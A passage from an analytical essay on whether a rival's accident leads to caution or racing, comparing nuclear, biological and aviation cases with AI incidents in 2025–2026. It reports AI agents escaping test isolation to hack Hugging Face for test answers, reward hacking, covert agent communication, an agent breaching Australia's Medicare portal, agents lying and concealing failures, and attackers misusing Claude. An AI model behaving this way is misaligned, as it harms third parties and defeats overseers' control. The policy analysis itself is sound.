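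The leak led to neither racing nor caution in the United States. President Richard Nixon had given up biological weapons in 1969, and his successors did not revive the program. The army still studied anthrax for defense at Fort Detrick in Maryland, but the assessment of March 1980 covered what the Soviets were making, not whether a filter might fail in Maryland. The leak did not endanger Americans, and no domestic movement was campaigning against such laboratories.

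The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk is strong evidence that a lack of intent does not by itself prevent a hostile reading. American officials knew it was an accident and still took it as proof of bad faith. They also had better grounds for suspicion than after Chernobyl, because having an anthrax plant broke a Soviet promise and having a reactor at a power station did not.

### Flight 007, 1983

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747 flying from New York to Seoul, and killed all 269 people on board, including an American congressman. The airliner was hundreds of miles off course because, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Death of Korean Air Lines Flight 007* (2013), its crew had not noticed that the autopilot was holding a fixed heading instead of following the planned route. The plane crossed Kamchatka and then Sakhalin, both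 closely guarded, and Soviet controllers mistook it for an American RC-135 spy plane that had been circling nearby. When the airliner climbed on instructions from Tokyo, they thought it was trying to get away.

The pilot meant to destroy the plane, but he and his commanders did not know that it was full of civilians. Reagan insisted that they did, arguing in a televised address on 5 September that only airliners flew so straight and so high for so long (Reagan Library), and that there was "no way a pilot could mistake" the plane for anything but an airliner.

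By 2 September, however, American intelligence agencies already believed that the Soviets had thought they were chasing a reconnaissance plane for most or all of the flight. The public learned this only years later, when a congressman released State Department letters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets May Have Erred on KAL Jet*. The newspaper could not say whether Reagan had read the intelligence reports.

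The same letters defended him with a different argument, that Soviet forces had a duty to identify the plane before firing and that neither the pilot nor his controller had tried to. Officials told Time much the same in *Second Opinion*. This accusation of recklessness fits the evidence far better than Reagan's did. A CIA historian later wrote that the charge should have been something like "criminally negligent manslaughter, not premeditated murder", but that the official position never changed.

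The Reagan administration thought the shootdown confirmed what it already believed. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 102*, which contained Reagan's orders for the response, said the shootdown "confirms the basis of our existing policy of realism and strength". It also called Soviet brutality "an opportunity" to spoil Moscow's image as a peacemaker. A senior White House aide told reporters that the shootdown was further evidence that the Soviet Union was "essentially evil" (Time's *Atrocity In the Skies*).

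The practical measures were milder than the language. The directive sought a boycott of Aeroflot, the Soviet airline, and a publicity campaign. Italy and Japan suspended flights for only two weeks, according to a list held by the Reagan Library. Others wanted to go further. In *The KAL 007 Massacre*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Hamm argued that nobody could trust the Soviet government to respect nuclear deterrence, so the United States should build missile defences.

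The shootdown gave Reagan a new argument for the arms build-up he was already pursuing, but the votes in Congress give no sign that it won over many opponents. The House had already voted in July, by 220 to 207, to keep the MX missile, the most disputed weapon in the annual bill authorising military spending, and had passed its own version of the bill by 305 to 114 (Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 248* (1983)). Congress passed the bill two weeks after the shootdown, and Reagan said it had backed its outrage with "a firm statement of American resolve" (Reagan Library (1983)). The House vote that September was closer, at 266 to 152, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 322* (1983), though the two votes on the bill are not strictly comparable because the later version was a compromise with the Senate.

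The shootdown also led to some caution. A resolution in Congress demanded that the Soviets change their air defence procedures to protect airliners (Voteview), and in 1984 the members of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, agreed to add a ban on firing at civil aircraft to their treaty. Americans still blamed only the Soviets, although their own forces also had to identify aircraft by radar within a few minutes. In July 1988 an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, the USS *Vincennes*, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed 290 people.

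Having the same technology as a rival therefore makes people worry about it only if someone points out the resemblance. In September 1983 hardly anyone in Washington had a reason to do that, but after Chernobyl 18 groups did so within a day of the first American reports.

### Nyonoksa, 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a missile range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of the state nuclear company and reportedly two servicemen. Radiation levels jumped in a nearby city, and local demand for iodine rose, according to The Moscow Times (2019). Two months later an American official told the United Nations that a nuclear reaction had caused the explosion while Russian crews were recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the seabed, where it had lain since a failed test (DiNanno (2019), in *General Debate Statement*). The missile, the Burevestnik, has a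 reactor that is meant to let it fly almost any distance. President Vladimir Putin had boasted in 2018 that no defence could stop it.

Four days after the explosion, President Trump wrote on Twitter that the United States was "learning much" from it and had "similar, though more advanced, technology". Webb (2019), in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*, found no evidence that the country was developing nuclear-powered aircraft, an idea it had abandoned long before as too expensive and impractical. Trump also wrote in the message that people were worried about the air around the site "and far beyond", so he treated the accident partly as a contest and partly as a danger.

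Trump's officials mostly complained of recklessness and secrecy. Several Russian stations that monitor radioactive particles stopped sending data within days of the explosion. Russia also told the IAEA that the notification treaty adopted after Chernobyl did not apply, because the site was unrelated to the peaceful use of nuclear energy. DiNanno said in an interview that the radiation cloud "was not dangerous per se" and that Washington objected to the cover-up (Bugos (2019), in *U.S. Reveals Assessment of Russian Explosion*). In 2020 Marshall Billingslea, Trump's nominee for a senior arms control post, told senators that the missile was "nothing more than a flying Chernobyl" and should not exist (The Moscow Times' *Trump Nominee to Russia* (2020)).

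U.S. officials asked for arms control that would cover the Burevestnik. The United States did not build a rival missile, despite Trump's boast, so it had none to restrict at home.

When the missile failed, Trump only claimed that the United States was ahead. In October 2025, when he was president again, Russia announced a successful test of the same missile. He at first called the announcement inappropriate and told Putin to end the war in Ukraine instead (Vakulina 2025). Within days he announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis", according to *Russia's Latest Nuclear Saber-Rattling*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

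This is the closest any of the cases comes to a controlled comparison, and it suggests that a display of capability makes racing more likely. The comparison is far from perfect, though. The Jamestown Foundation's *Nuclear Means Come to Front of Putin's Long-War Strategy* attributes Trump's order to a series of Russian announcements about new weapons, of which this test was only one. Relations were also much worse by 2025 because of the war. And the order led to less than first seemed likely, since the Energy Department explained that the tests would involve no nuclear detonations (Chatham House's *Russia and the US put nuclear testing back on the table* (2025)).

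### COVID-19 and risky virus research

Scientists and governments still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. Doctors identified the first known cases in late 2019 in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a laboratory that studies bat coronaviruses. Some people think the virus escaped from a laboratory, perhaps after researchers had altered it. Others think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals. If they are right, Americans limited their own research because they suspected a laboratory accident that never happened.

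The dispute centred on gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus or microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily, often to learn how it might evolve. In May 2025 Trump signed an order that blamed several parties. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) accused the Biden administration of "recklessness" for supervising such work too loosely at home and funding research in China, where it said no one could reasonably be expected to enforce safety rules. It said that COVID-19 had "revealed the risk of such practices", without saying outright that the virus had come from a laboratory. Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* objected that even this relied on an unproven claim.

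Trump's order cut off federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern like China and Iran", as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) described them. It also suspended such federally funded research in the United States until the government had a new policy. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. By restricting American laboratories too, Trump extended the blame from China to the research itself.

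The new policy, released in July 2026, states that some research should not take place "domestically or abroad in any circumstance" (U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)). The director of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, called it the first explicit federal ban on dangerous gain-of-function work (NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)). The policy was due to take effect in mid-November, according to *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

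The ban covers seven kinds of experiment, including work that might help a pathogen spread or evade the immune system, and the revival of extinct pathogens such as the 1918 influenza virus. According to an article that the Chinese news site Huxiu republished in September, forty projects paused since 2025 will stay paused, about half of them connected with tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In the article, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, says the policy might turn out too loose or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

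These limits had causes besides the pandemic. Scientists had argued about such experiments for years before it, and the government had stopped funding some of them between 2014 and 2017. The Biden administration wrote rules in 2024 that were due to take effect on 6 May 2025, the day after Trump signed the order that replaced them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Both parties had moved towards tighter control, but the outright ban and the harsh words about China came from an administration that also wanted to condemn its predecessor.

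### Comparing the five cases

In the table, "yes" means that the case had a feature that might explain caution. The COVID-19 entries assume that the virus came from a laboratory, as those who wanted the limits believed.

| Feature | Chernobyl | Sverdlovsk | Flight 007 | Nyonoksa | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No superior capability shown | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No intent | Yes | Leak yes, programme no | Deliberate shot at a mistaken target | Yes | Yes |
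| Harm crossed borders | Yes | No | Foreigners died, but no lasting danger | Hardly | Yes |
| Related American technology | Yes | Defensive research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Opposition already at home | Yes | Little | Little | No | Yes |
| No decisive prize | Yes | Doubtful | No | Doubtful | Mostly |
| **Main American response** | Some caution | Accusations, harder arms talks | Sanctions, case for arms build-up | Boast, calls for arms control | Blame of China, limits at home |

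A rival's lack of superior capability cannot explain caution on its own. Flight 007 exposed an air defence system in near chaos, and the Burevestnik blew up, but neither made Americans doubt their own technology. That lack may still be necessary for caution. Sputnik and the successful missile test of 2025 both brought calls to match the rival, and people seem unlikely to slow down a technology in which they have just learned they are behind.

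Intent works in a similar way, except that what people believe about it matters more than the truth. Reagan told Americans, wrongly, that the Soviets had knowingly killed airline passengers. After Sverdlovsk, the officials correctly believed that the leak was an accident but that the weapons programme was deliberate. Nobody could plausibly explain Chernobyl by a hidden purpose, because the Soviet Union had blown up its own power station and irradiated its own people.

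The remaining four explanations fit better. Chernobyl and COVID-19 were the only cases with all four features: ordinary people abroad were in continuing danger, their countries had a version of the same technology, it already had critics there, and restricting it would do little harm to those countries' position against the rival. These were also the two cases that led to limits in those countries. But because the four features occur together in both, the cases cannot show whether all four are necessary or one or two had most of the effect. The five cases also cover at most five of the 64 possible combinations of six features that can each be present or absent.

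A simpler explanation for the same facts could be whether the accident was military or civilian. Sverdlovsk, flight 007 and Nyonoksa all involved a rival's armed forces, while Chernobyl and the Wuhan laboratory were civilian, at least officially. People expect a rival's armed forces to be hostile. Military technology also tends to promise an advantage over the enemy and to attract less organised opposition, so this one difference could account for several rows of the table. The N Reactor is a partial exception, because Chernobyl led the United States to shut a military reactor. But Chernobyl was itself a civilian accident, and the N Reactor resembled the reactor that exploded there.

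Secrecy does not distinguish the cases, since Moscow concealed something in all four Soviet and Russian accidents and China restricted outside investigation of the pandemic's origin. The Soviet government explained Chernobyl within four months, but it blamed the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on tainted meat until the Soviet Union dissolved. Its candour about Chernobyl in Vienna may have kept suspicion from growing, though the COVID-19 limits came about without such candour.

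Chernobyl's effects varied between Western countries, and West Germans reacted much more strongly than Americans. Fallout and domestic politics can explain this difference, since opposition rose more where the dose was higher, and protest grew most where activists already had a target. Capability, intent and the lack of a prize cannot explain it, because all these countries faced the same accident by the same rival. Fallout and domestic politics therefore help to explain how cautious a country became, but they are less informative about why none of them chose to race.

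They also show a weakness in the table, which compares American responses throughout. Americans reacted less to Chernobyl than most Europeans did, so much of the contrast between Chernobyl and the hostile cases comes from Europe. Looking at how West Germans or Italians understood Sverdlovsk or flight 007 might be a fairer test.

### Was there a race to join?

A more serious problem with the comparison is that racing in nuclear power may not have been an option in 1986. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors years before the accident, and the accident revealed no Soviet capability for the West to match. No Western utility wanted an RBMK, and building more reactors would have given a Western country no power over the Soviet Union. The real alternative to caution was to carry on as before, which is roughly what the French government did.

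Governments had once competed to develop nuclear power. In 1954 the Soviet Union connected the world's first nuclear power station to a public grid, at Obninsk near Moscow. Two years later Democrats in Congress backed a bill for the American government to build large power reactors itself, partly because they feared that the Soviets and the British were pulling ahead, but the House of Representatives rejected it. A Soviet reactor accident in those years would have been a better test of whether a rival's accident leads to caution or racing, because some American politicians then saw a race worth winning. By 1986 reactors were an established product, and Western manufacturers competed mainly with one another for a shrinking number of orders.

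If the objection is right, Chernobyl is evidence that a rival's accident can overcome indifference or inertia, but much weaker evidence that one can overcome a strong wish to get ahead. The lack of a prize would then be a more important explanation than its single row in the table suggests, because without a prize there was no racing for the other five features to prevent.

The cases in which the government was competing with a rival support the objection. The United States was still competing with the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons in 1986, and it gave up the N Reactor for good only once it could spare the plutonium. Trump's order of May 2025 restricted a few kinds of experiment, but in it he also promised to keep "driving global leadership in biotechnology". In both cases the government accepted caution where it did little to weaken its position against its rival, and kept competing elsewhere.

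## How have AI accidents and Chinese AI advances been read so far?

Western governments had little to gain from a nuclear power race in 1986, but the United States and China both expect AI to bring economic and military advantages. Since 2025, people have had to interpret a Chinese AI success, a Chinese attack carried out with American AI, and several American AI accidents. As of early December 2026, there was no public report of an accident with a Chinese AI system causing serious harm in another country.

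### DeepSeek's "Sputnik moment"

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that anyone could download free and that came close to OpenAI's best public model in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for R1's base model cost about $5.6 million. That figure left out earlier research and the price of the chips, but many people compared it with the billions that American companies were spending in total. On 26 January Marc Andreessen, an American technology investor, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The next day the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, and President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

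Washington treated R1 as a reason to compete harder. At a summit in Paris two weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In April the administration stopped Nvidia from selling one of its chips to China without a licence, but reversed this that summer. In July it published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. Some politicians also saw DeepSeek's success as hostile. A House committee called the company a "profound threat" to national security, accusing it of sending Americans' data to China and copying American models.

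Much of this would probably have happened without DeepSeek. Trump took office on the day R1 appeared and immediately cancelled an order by President Biden that made leading AI companies share their safety tests with the government. According to *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), his officials had arrived intending to speed up American AI and leave the industry largely alone. Trump ordered the AI plan on 23 January, three days before Andreessen's post. DeepSeek gave people who already wanted to race a new argument, much as the shooting down of flight 007 did for Reagan's arms build-up. Andreessen had money in AI companies and had opposed Biden's rules, so he had as much reason to spread the comparison as Lyndon Johnson's advisers had in 1957.

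### A Chinese attack with an American model

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, for example by writing and running programs. On 13 November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported that attackers had used Claude as an agent to try to break into about 30 organisations worldwide, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It said the attackers had presented the job to Claude as legitimate security testing, and estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

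This was an AI attack, so it was natural to read it as aggression. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. But the attribution came only from Anthropic, which published little evidence outsiders could check, and some security researchers doubted that Claude had worked so independently. Anthropic acknowledged that the model had sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work.

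Some of the loudest arguments after the attack were about AI and hardly about China. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, wanted Congress to make regulating AI a national priority at once. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Murphy was "being played" by people who wanted rules that would shut out competitors. As after 11 September, a deliberate attack prompted calls for stricter rules at home. The attackers had used an American product, so Americans could hold the Chinese government responsible and still worry about their own technology.

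### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards and was relying on isolated computers to keep them off the internet. The models reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. They obtained a limited amount of private data.

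OpenAI's explanation changed over the following weeks. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described a "highly isolated" test and models that were "hyperfocused" on solving it. In a fuller account published on 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI put more of the blame on its own training and testing. Training had reinforced increasingly elaborate forms of cheating. The agents rarely gave up, even though 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents had also found unauthorised ways to exchange messages, and they took on one another's goals. One team at OpenAI had noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp how much the agents were communicating.

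The official account of Chernobyl shifted in a similar direction over six years, from the operators' mistakes towards the reactor's design. OpenAI's account shifted in five weeks, and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation on the same day.

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, blame the industry as a whole. They argue that competition between companies, and between the United States and China, leads developers to treat each release without a disaster as proof of safety. They found the same pattern before Three Mile Island, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They acknowledge that their comparison cannot show how often this pattern ends in disaster, because they chose three organisations that had failed.

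Critics disagreed over the word "rogue". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, quoted by Common Dreams, objected that it implies the models acted independently, when they had been told to perform a badly designed task. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute wrote on X that "the AI itself was the attacker" and that an AI can cause harm without anyone misusing it. They disagreed about where to place the blame, as people did after Chernobyl. Khlaaf's account puts it on the company that set the test, while Wildeford's extends it to any developer whose models are capable enough.

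### Rules or racing?

Safety experts had predicted for years that governments would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", and Kahn and Forlini asked whether the Hugging Face incident was one. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, demanded compulsory independent testing, compulsory incident disclosure and international cooperation. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order large developers to slow or shut down their most powerful models. The bill cited the incident, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft was dated 13 July, before anyone had disclosed it. The bill's reporting requirement would cover only incidents outside structured testing, so it probably would not have applied to this one.

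Washington had already begun to move away from its hands-off policy that spring. In April Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that it alarmed American security officials and financial regulators. Kahn and Forlini report that Trump responded in June with an order inviting companies to let the government test models before release. Participation was voluntary, but the government soon put temporary export controls on Anthropic's two strongest models and asked OpenAI to hold one back. A display of capability can therefore lead to caution instead of racing when it comes from an American company rather than a rival country's.

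The Hugging Face incident also produced arguments for competing with China, although China had no part in it. Hugging Face investigated the break-in with a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, because leading American models kept refusing to analyse the attack. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concluded that the United States should support open models that could match the Chinese ones. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, expected governments to restrict open models instead. Ricky Ho, a fund manager in Singapore quoted by Common Dreams, noted that OpenAI's disclosure came days after the Chinese company Moonshot showed off its Kimi K3 model. He thought Kimi K3 had turned the American debate towards how to preserve the country's lead.

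### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

The clearest case so far of an AI accident making a foreign government more cautious is in Australia. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme, after failing to get unpublished data from a government health agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It retrieved unpublished statistics, but OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said its models had entered several government websites without authorisation "during internal training and evaluation". The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) called the breach the first known case of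 an AI agent hacking a government website.

Australia learned of the breach much later than Hugging Face learned who had attacked it:

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion begins | 10 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI notices | 19 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| Public learns of the intrusion | 16 July, from Hugging Face | Late September, from the government |

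OpenAI took 84 days to warn Australia. For most of that time it did not know what its agent had done. It found out when it reviewed old test runs after the Hugging Face incident, then waited four more weeks before giving the warning. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays OpenAI's explanation that it had wanted to finish investigating first. The article also relays a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September without mentioning the breach.

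The Australian government was also slow. OpenAI had written to a public tip-off inbox that staff checked once a day, and Information Age found that the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, called the incident "completely unacceptable", but said that it was not "malicious" and that there was no evidence of harm (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*). He said the agent had been told "no" and had found a way round the barriers. This is the recklessness reading, and his government extended the blame to the whole industry.

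On 10 November Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose heavy penalties. Companies would have to report misbehaving models and cyber incidents, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), and the government plans to introduce the bill in 2027. The government also accepted 18 recommendations from an official review, including one to consider a new crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded" (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)).

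The plans are less settled than the announcement suggested. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes that the review asked the government only to "consider" compulsory reporting. The government did not publish the review's findings, and OpenAI will face no criminal penalties for the breach.

### How much did the breach change?

Australia was already moving towards stricter AI rules. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that, before the breach became public, the government had taken a tougher tone on AI and was preparing laws for 2027. In a Lowy Institute poll in June, months before the disclosure, 64 per cent of Australians thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. Pearlman writes that the government used the breach to strengthen its case for joining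 more than 20 other countries in a call for control of the most advanced models. The breach probably had most influence on the reporting duty, which would address delays like OpenAI's.

Several conditions that accompanied caution after Chernobyl were also present in this case. The agent had crossed a border, Australians used the same kind of technology, and critics of AI were ready to use the news. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told reporters that Australia would prosecute a human who had done such hacking. The harm was very small compared with Chernobyl's, but people could easily imagine something worse because Medicare is one of the country's most valued institutions and holds medical information about most residents.

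Australia also had little to lose in the AI race, because it has no company that builds the most advanced models. After Chernobyl, West Germans and Italians argued about reactors that they owned and depended on, whereas Australia's rules would fall mainly on American companies. Those companies put up little resistance to reporting rules. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches. The rules still carry some risk for Australia, which wants to attract data centres. Economists expect the building programme to be worth A$150 billion by 2030, and OpenAI is a partner in one of the largest projects. Albanese told the United Nations that "we can't ignore AI or prevent it", and his caution means stricter rules rather than less AI.

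The biggest difference from Chernobyl is that the United States is Australia's closest military ally. When OpenAI described the breach as unintentional, Albanese had no strategic reason to suspect that Washington had ordered it, and he publicly ruled out malice within days. Experiments on blame have found that people are less ready to accept such an explanation from an opponent. Despite the alliance, the two governments were already quarrelling over Australia's social media ban for under-16s, but that dispute was about regulating companies and gave Australians no reason to fear that the intrusion was the start of something hostile.

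### How China read the American accidents

China is the only country where people have had to interpret AI accidents that came from their main rival. On 17 September 2026 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published an article about OpenAI agents that had taken over a German programmers' website in May and June. According to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026), the agents had posted more than 10,000 messages, sharing test answers and ways around their restrictions. The ministry warned that safeguards were falling behind the technology and needed strengthening.

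An intelligence agency has professional reasons to look for hostile intent, but the ministry drew a lesson about AI agents in general. The article is therefore some evidence that a rival can read an AI accident as recklessness and extend the blame. The evidence is weak because the website was German, so China had nothing to retaliate for, and because the ministry often publishes warnings to make Chinese citizens more careful about security.

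*What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, a newspaper column by Thorbecke (2026), reports that other Chinese officials and researchers have acknowledged the danger. Beijing has released a new version of its AI safety framework, which warns that AI may begin to accelerate its own development. Earlier versions gave companies nonbinding guidance. Thorbecke wants both countries to slow down and let their companies and researchers share safety information directly.

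The economist Kenneth Rogoff also favours cooperation. In *The AI arms race is putting safety last*, published in Pearls and Irritations, he describes a race that neither government is willing to slow. He compares the Hugging Face incident to the unproven theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and in both cases he blames human error and hubris instead of malice. The comparison puts an American company in the position many Americans have assigned to a Chinese laboratory.

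### When Chinese agents misbehave

Chinese AI systems have shown the same kinds of behaviour as American ones. AsiaOne's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) reports that agents running on Chinese models have deceived people, got around restrictions and concealed failures. In one case, agents running on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot made false claims about their own abilities.

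The closest Chinese parallel to the OpenAI incidents became public in October. Swarmchasers, which had been tracking such agents, reported that "rogue" agents on the cloud service of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, had made 2,818 attempts to reach Amap, a map service. Many of the attempts failed. On 16 October Tencent confirmed that agents it used to evaluate other companies' models had browsed the web in unintended ways. It denied that its own models were responsible, said it had found no deliberate targeting and promised tighter controls, according to The Straits Times' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026). The newspaper said this appeared to be the first such incident that a major Chinese company had acknowledged.

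Amap belongs to Alibaba, so one Chinese company's agents had caused trouble for another, and foreign governments had little reason to respond. Tencent's statement does show that a large Chinese company can admit to such an accident, though it came after outsiders had reported it. The Soviet Union also acknowledged the Chernobyl accident only after Sweden detected the fallout.

### What people mean by a "Chernobyl moment"

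People who talk about a "Chernobyl moment" for AI mean a disaster large enough to change how governments or the public treat the technology, but they disagree about whether the change would be welcome. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long campaigned for AI regulation, thinks governments may not act without such a disaster. At a summit in India, he said that most heads of leading AI companies privately admit the danger, and that some executives see a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case because it might bring serious regulation (Madhyamam Online's *AI guru Stuart Russell warns of a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster without regulation*). Elsewhere, Russell has attributed the best-case view to one unnamed chief executive.

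Russell's story rests on a private conversation with an unnamed person, so nobody can check it, and it supports a policy he already favours. The belief it reports is plausible, since several AI executives have warned publicly about their own technology. But Chernobyl is a weaker precedent for regulation than the story implies. The accident led to two treaties within five months, yet the American regulator decided after three years that its rules needed little change.

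Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*, published in the first half of 2025, uses the phrase to warn of "a public backlash that could cripple AI development". The article argues that a disaster could bring heavy regulation and let China overtake the United States. To prevent this, it recommends light but expert oversight, including a central system for reporting AI incidents, and it criticises plans to cut staff at the government agency that tests AI models. The fear of losing the race can therefore be an argument for adopting safety measures before an accident.

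Just Security's history probably overstates the effect of nuclear accidents. It cites statistics linking Three Mile Island to a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction worldwide, and reports that countries were more than 90 per cent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before. But Csereklyei found no worldwide effect from Three Mile Island, and American orders had dried up before that accident.

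Both uses of the phrase leave out that Chernobyl was, for the West, a rival's accident. Russell draws lessons from it about secrecy and weak governance that could apply to any country, and Just Security groups it with accidents in Pennsylvania and Japan. The disaster Just Security describes would turn Americans against American AI companies, and China would benefit by staying in the race. If the failed system were Chinese, Americans would first have to decide whether the failure was relevant to their own systems.

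## Would a Chinese AI accident be read as recklessness or as an attack?

A Chinese AI accident would make the West more careful, as Chernobyl did, only if four things were true:

1. People can tell that an AI system caused the harm.
2. They can tell that the system was Chinese.
3. They believe that nobody intended the harm.
4. They think their own AI systems share the fault.

If people suspect that China caused an AI disaster on purpose, they will see it as an attack. If they accept that it was an accident but think their own systems are sound, they will blame only China. Within weeks of Chernobyl, many West Germans and Italians believed that they knew the cause and who was responsible, that it was an accident, and that their own reactors could fail too. With AI, the cause, the culprit and the lack of intent would be harder to establish, but people might more easily see that their own systems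 share the fault.

### Tracing the harm

Radioactive fallout is unusually good evidence of what happened and where. Swedish scientists could tell from the mixture of substances in Chernobyl's fallout that it came from a reactor and not a bomb, and they used the wind direction to work out where to look. Because the reactor was at a fixed site, nobody could dispute whose it was.

When hospital computers fail, the cause could be criminals, a foreign army or a bad software update. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and forced hospitals to cancel operations, with no attacker and no AI involved. Even when a break-in is obvious, it may not be clear who did it. Hugging Face announced a break-in to its systems, and three days later OpenAI noticed that its own models had done it.

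Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object, among other things, that AI is digital and hard to detect. Hatz replies that such differences are useful, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. Fallout revealed the Chernobyl accident to other countries in 1986, but evidence of an AI accident would have to come from company records, which a company can withhold.

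It may also be unclear what makes a system Chinese. The developer of the model, the company running the agent, the person giving it instructions and the computers it runs on can all be in different countries. If they are, everyone involved in an accident would have some grounds for blaming someone else. Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models, so a criminal in Brazil could cause a disaster with one. The attackers Anthropic reported in 2025 were Chinese but used an American model. When agents on Tencent's cloud service misbehaved, Tencent replied that the models belonged to other companies.

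### Accident, attack or both

Chernobyl did its worst damage in the Soviet Union, so nobody took it for an attack on the West. A Chinese AI accident could harm only foreigners. The best evidence of intent would be the instructions people had given the AI agent, but outsiders would see only what the agent did. It might look for weak points, get past passwords and move from one computer to the next, as a government hacker would.

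Experiments on blame suggest that many people would tend to suspect a rival, but those experiments dealt with human wrongdoers. An AI agent can pursue a goal stubbornly and deceptively without its owners wanting it to. After the Medicare breach, Albanese distinguished the agent's behaviour from OpenAI's intentions, but he was speaking about an ally's company. An American who heard that a Chinese agent had lied to gain access to a hospital might take the lie as evidence of China's intentions.

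Americans have already had to judge a Chinese claim that an incident was an accident. In early 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. China called it a civilian weather craft blown off course. The Pentagon called it a spy balloon, the secretary of state postponed a trip to Beijing, and the House of Representatives condemned China by 419 votes to none. American officials later said that the wind had probably carried the balloon off its planned route, though they still believed China had built it for spying. Americans responded mainly to the spying programme behind the accident, as they had to the weapons programme behind the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

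American officials are also unlikely to treat a Chinese company as separate from its government. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, as Lim and Kok reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). The agencies thought the Chinese government had probably known. China called the accusation groundless. If one of those companies caused a disaster and said it had acted alone, Americans would already have heard their own government link the company's conduct to the Chinese government.

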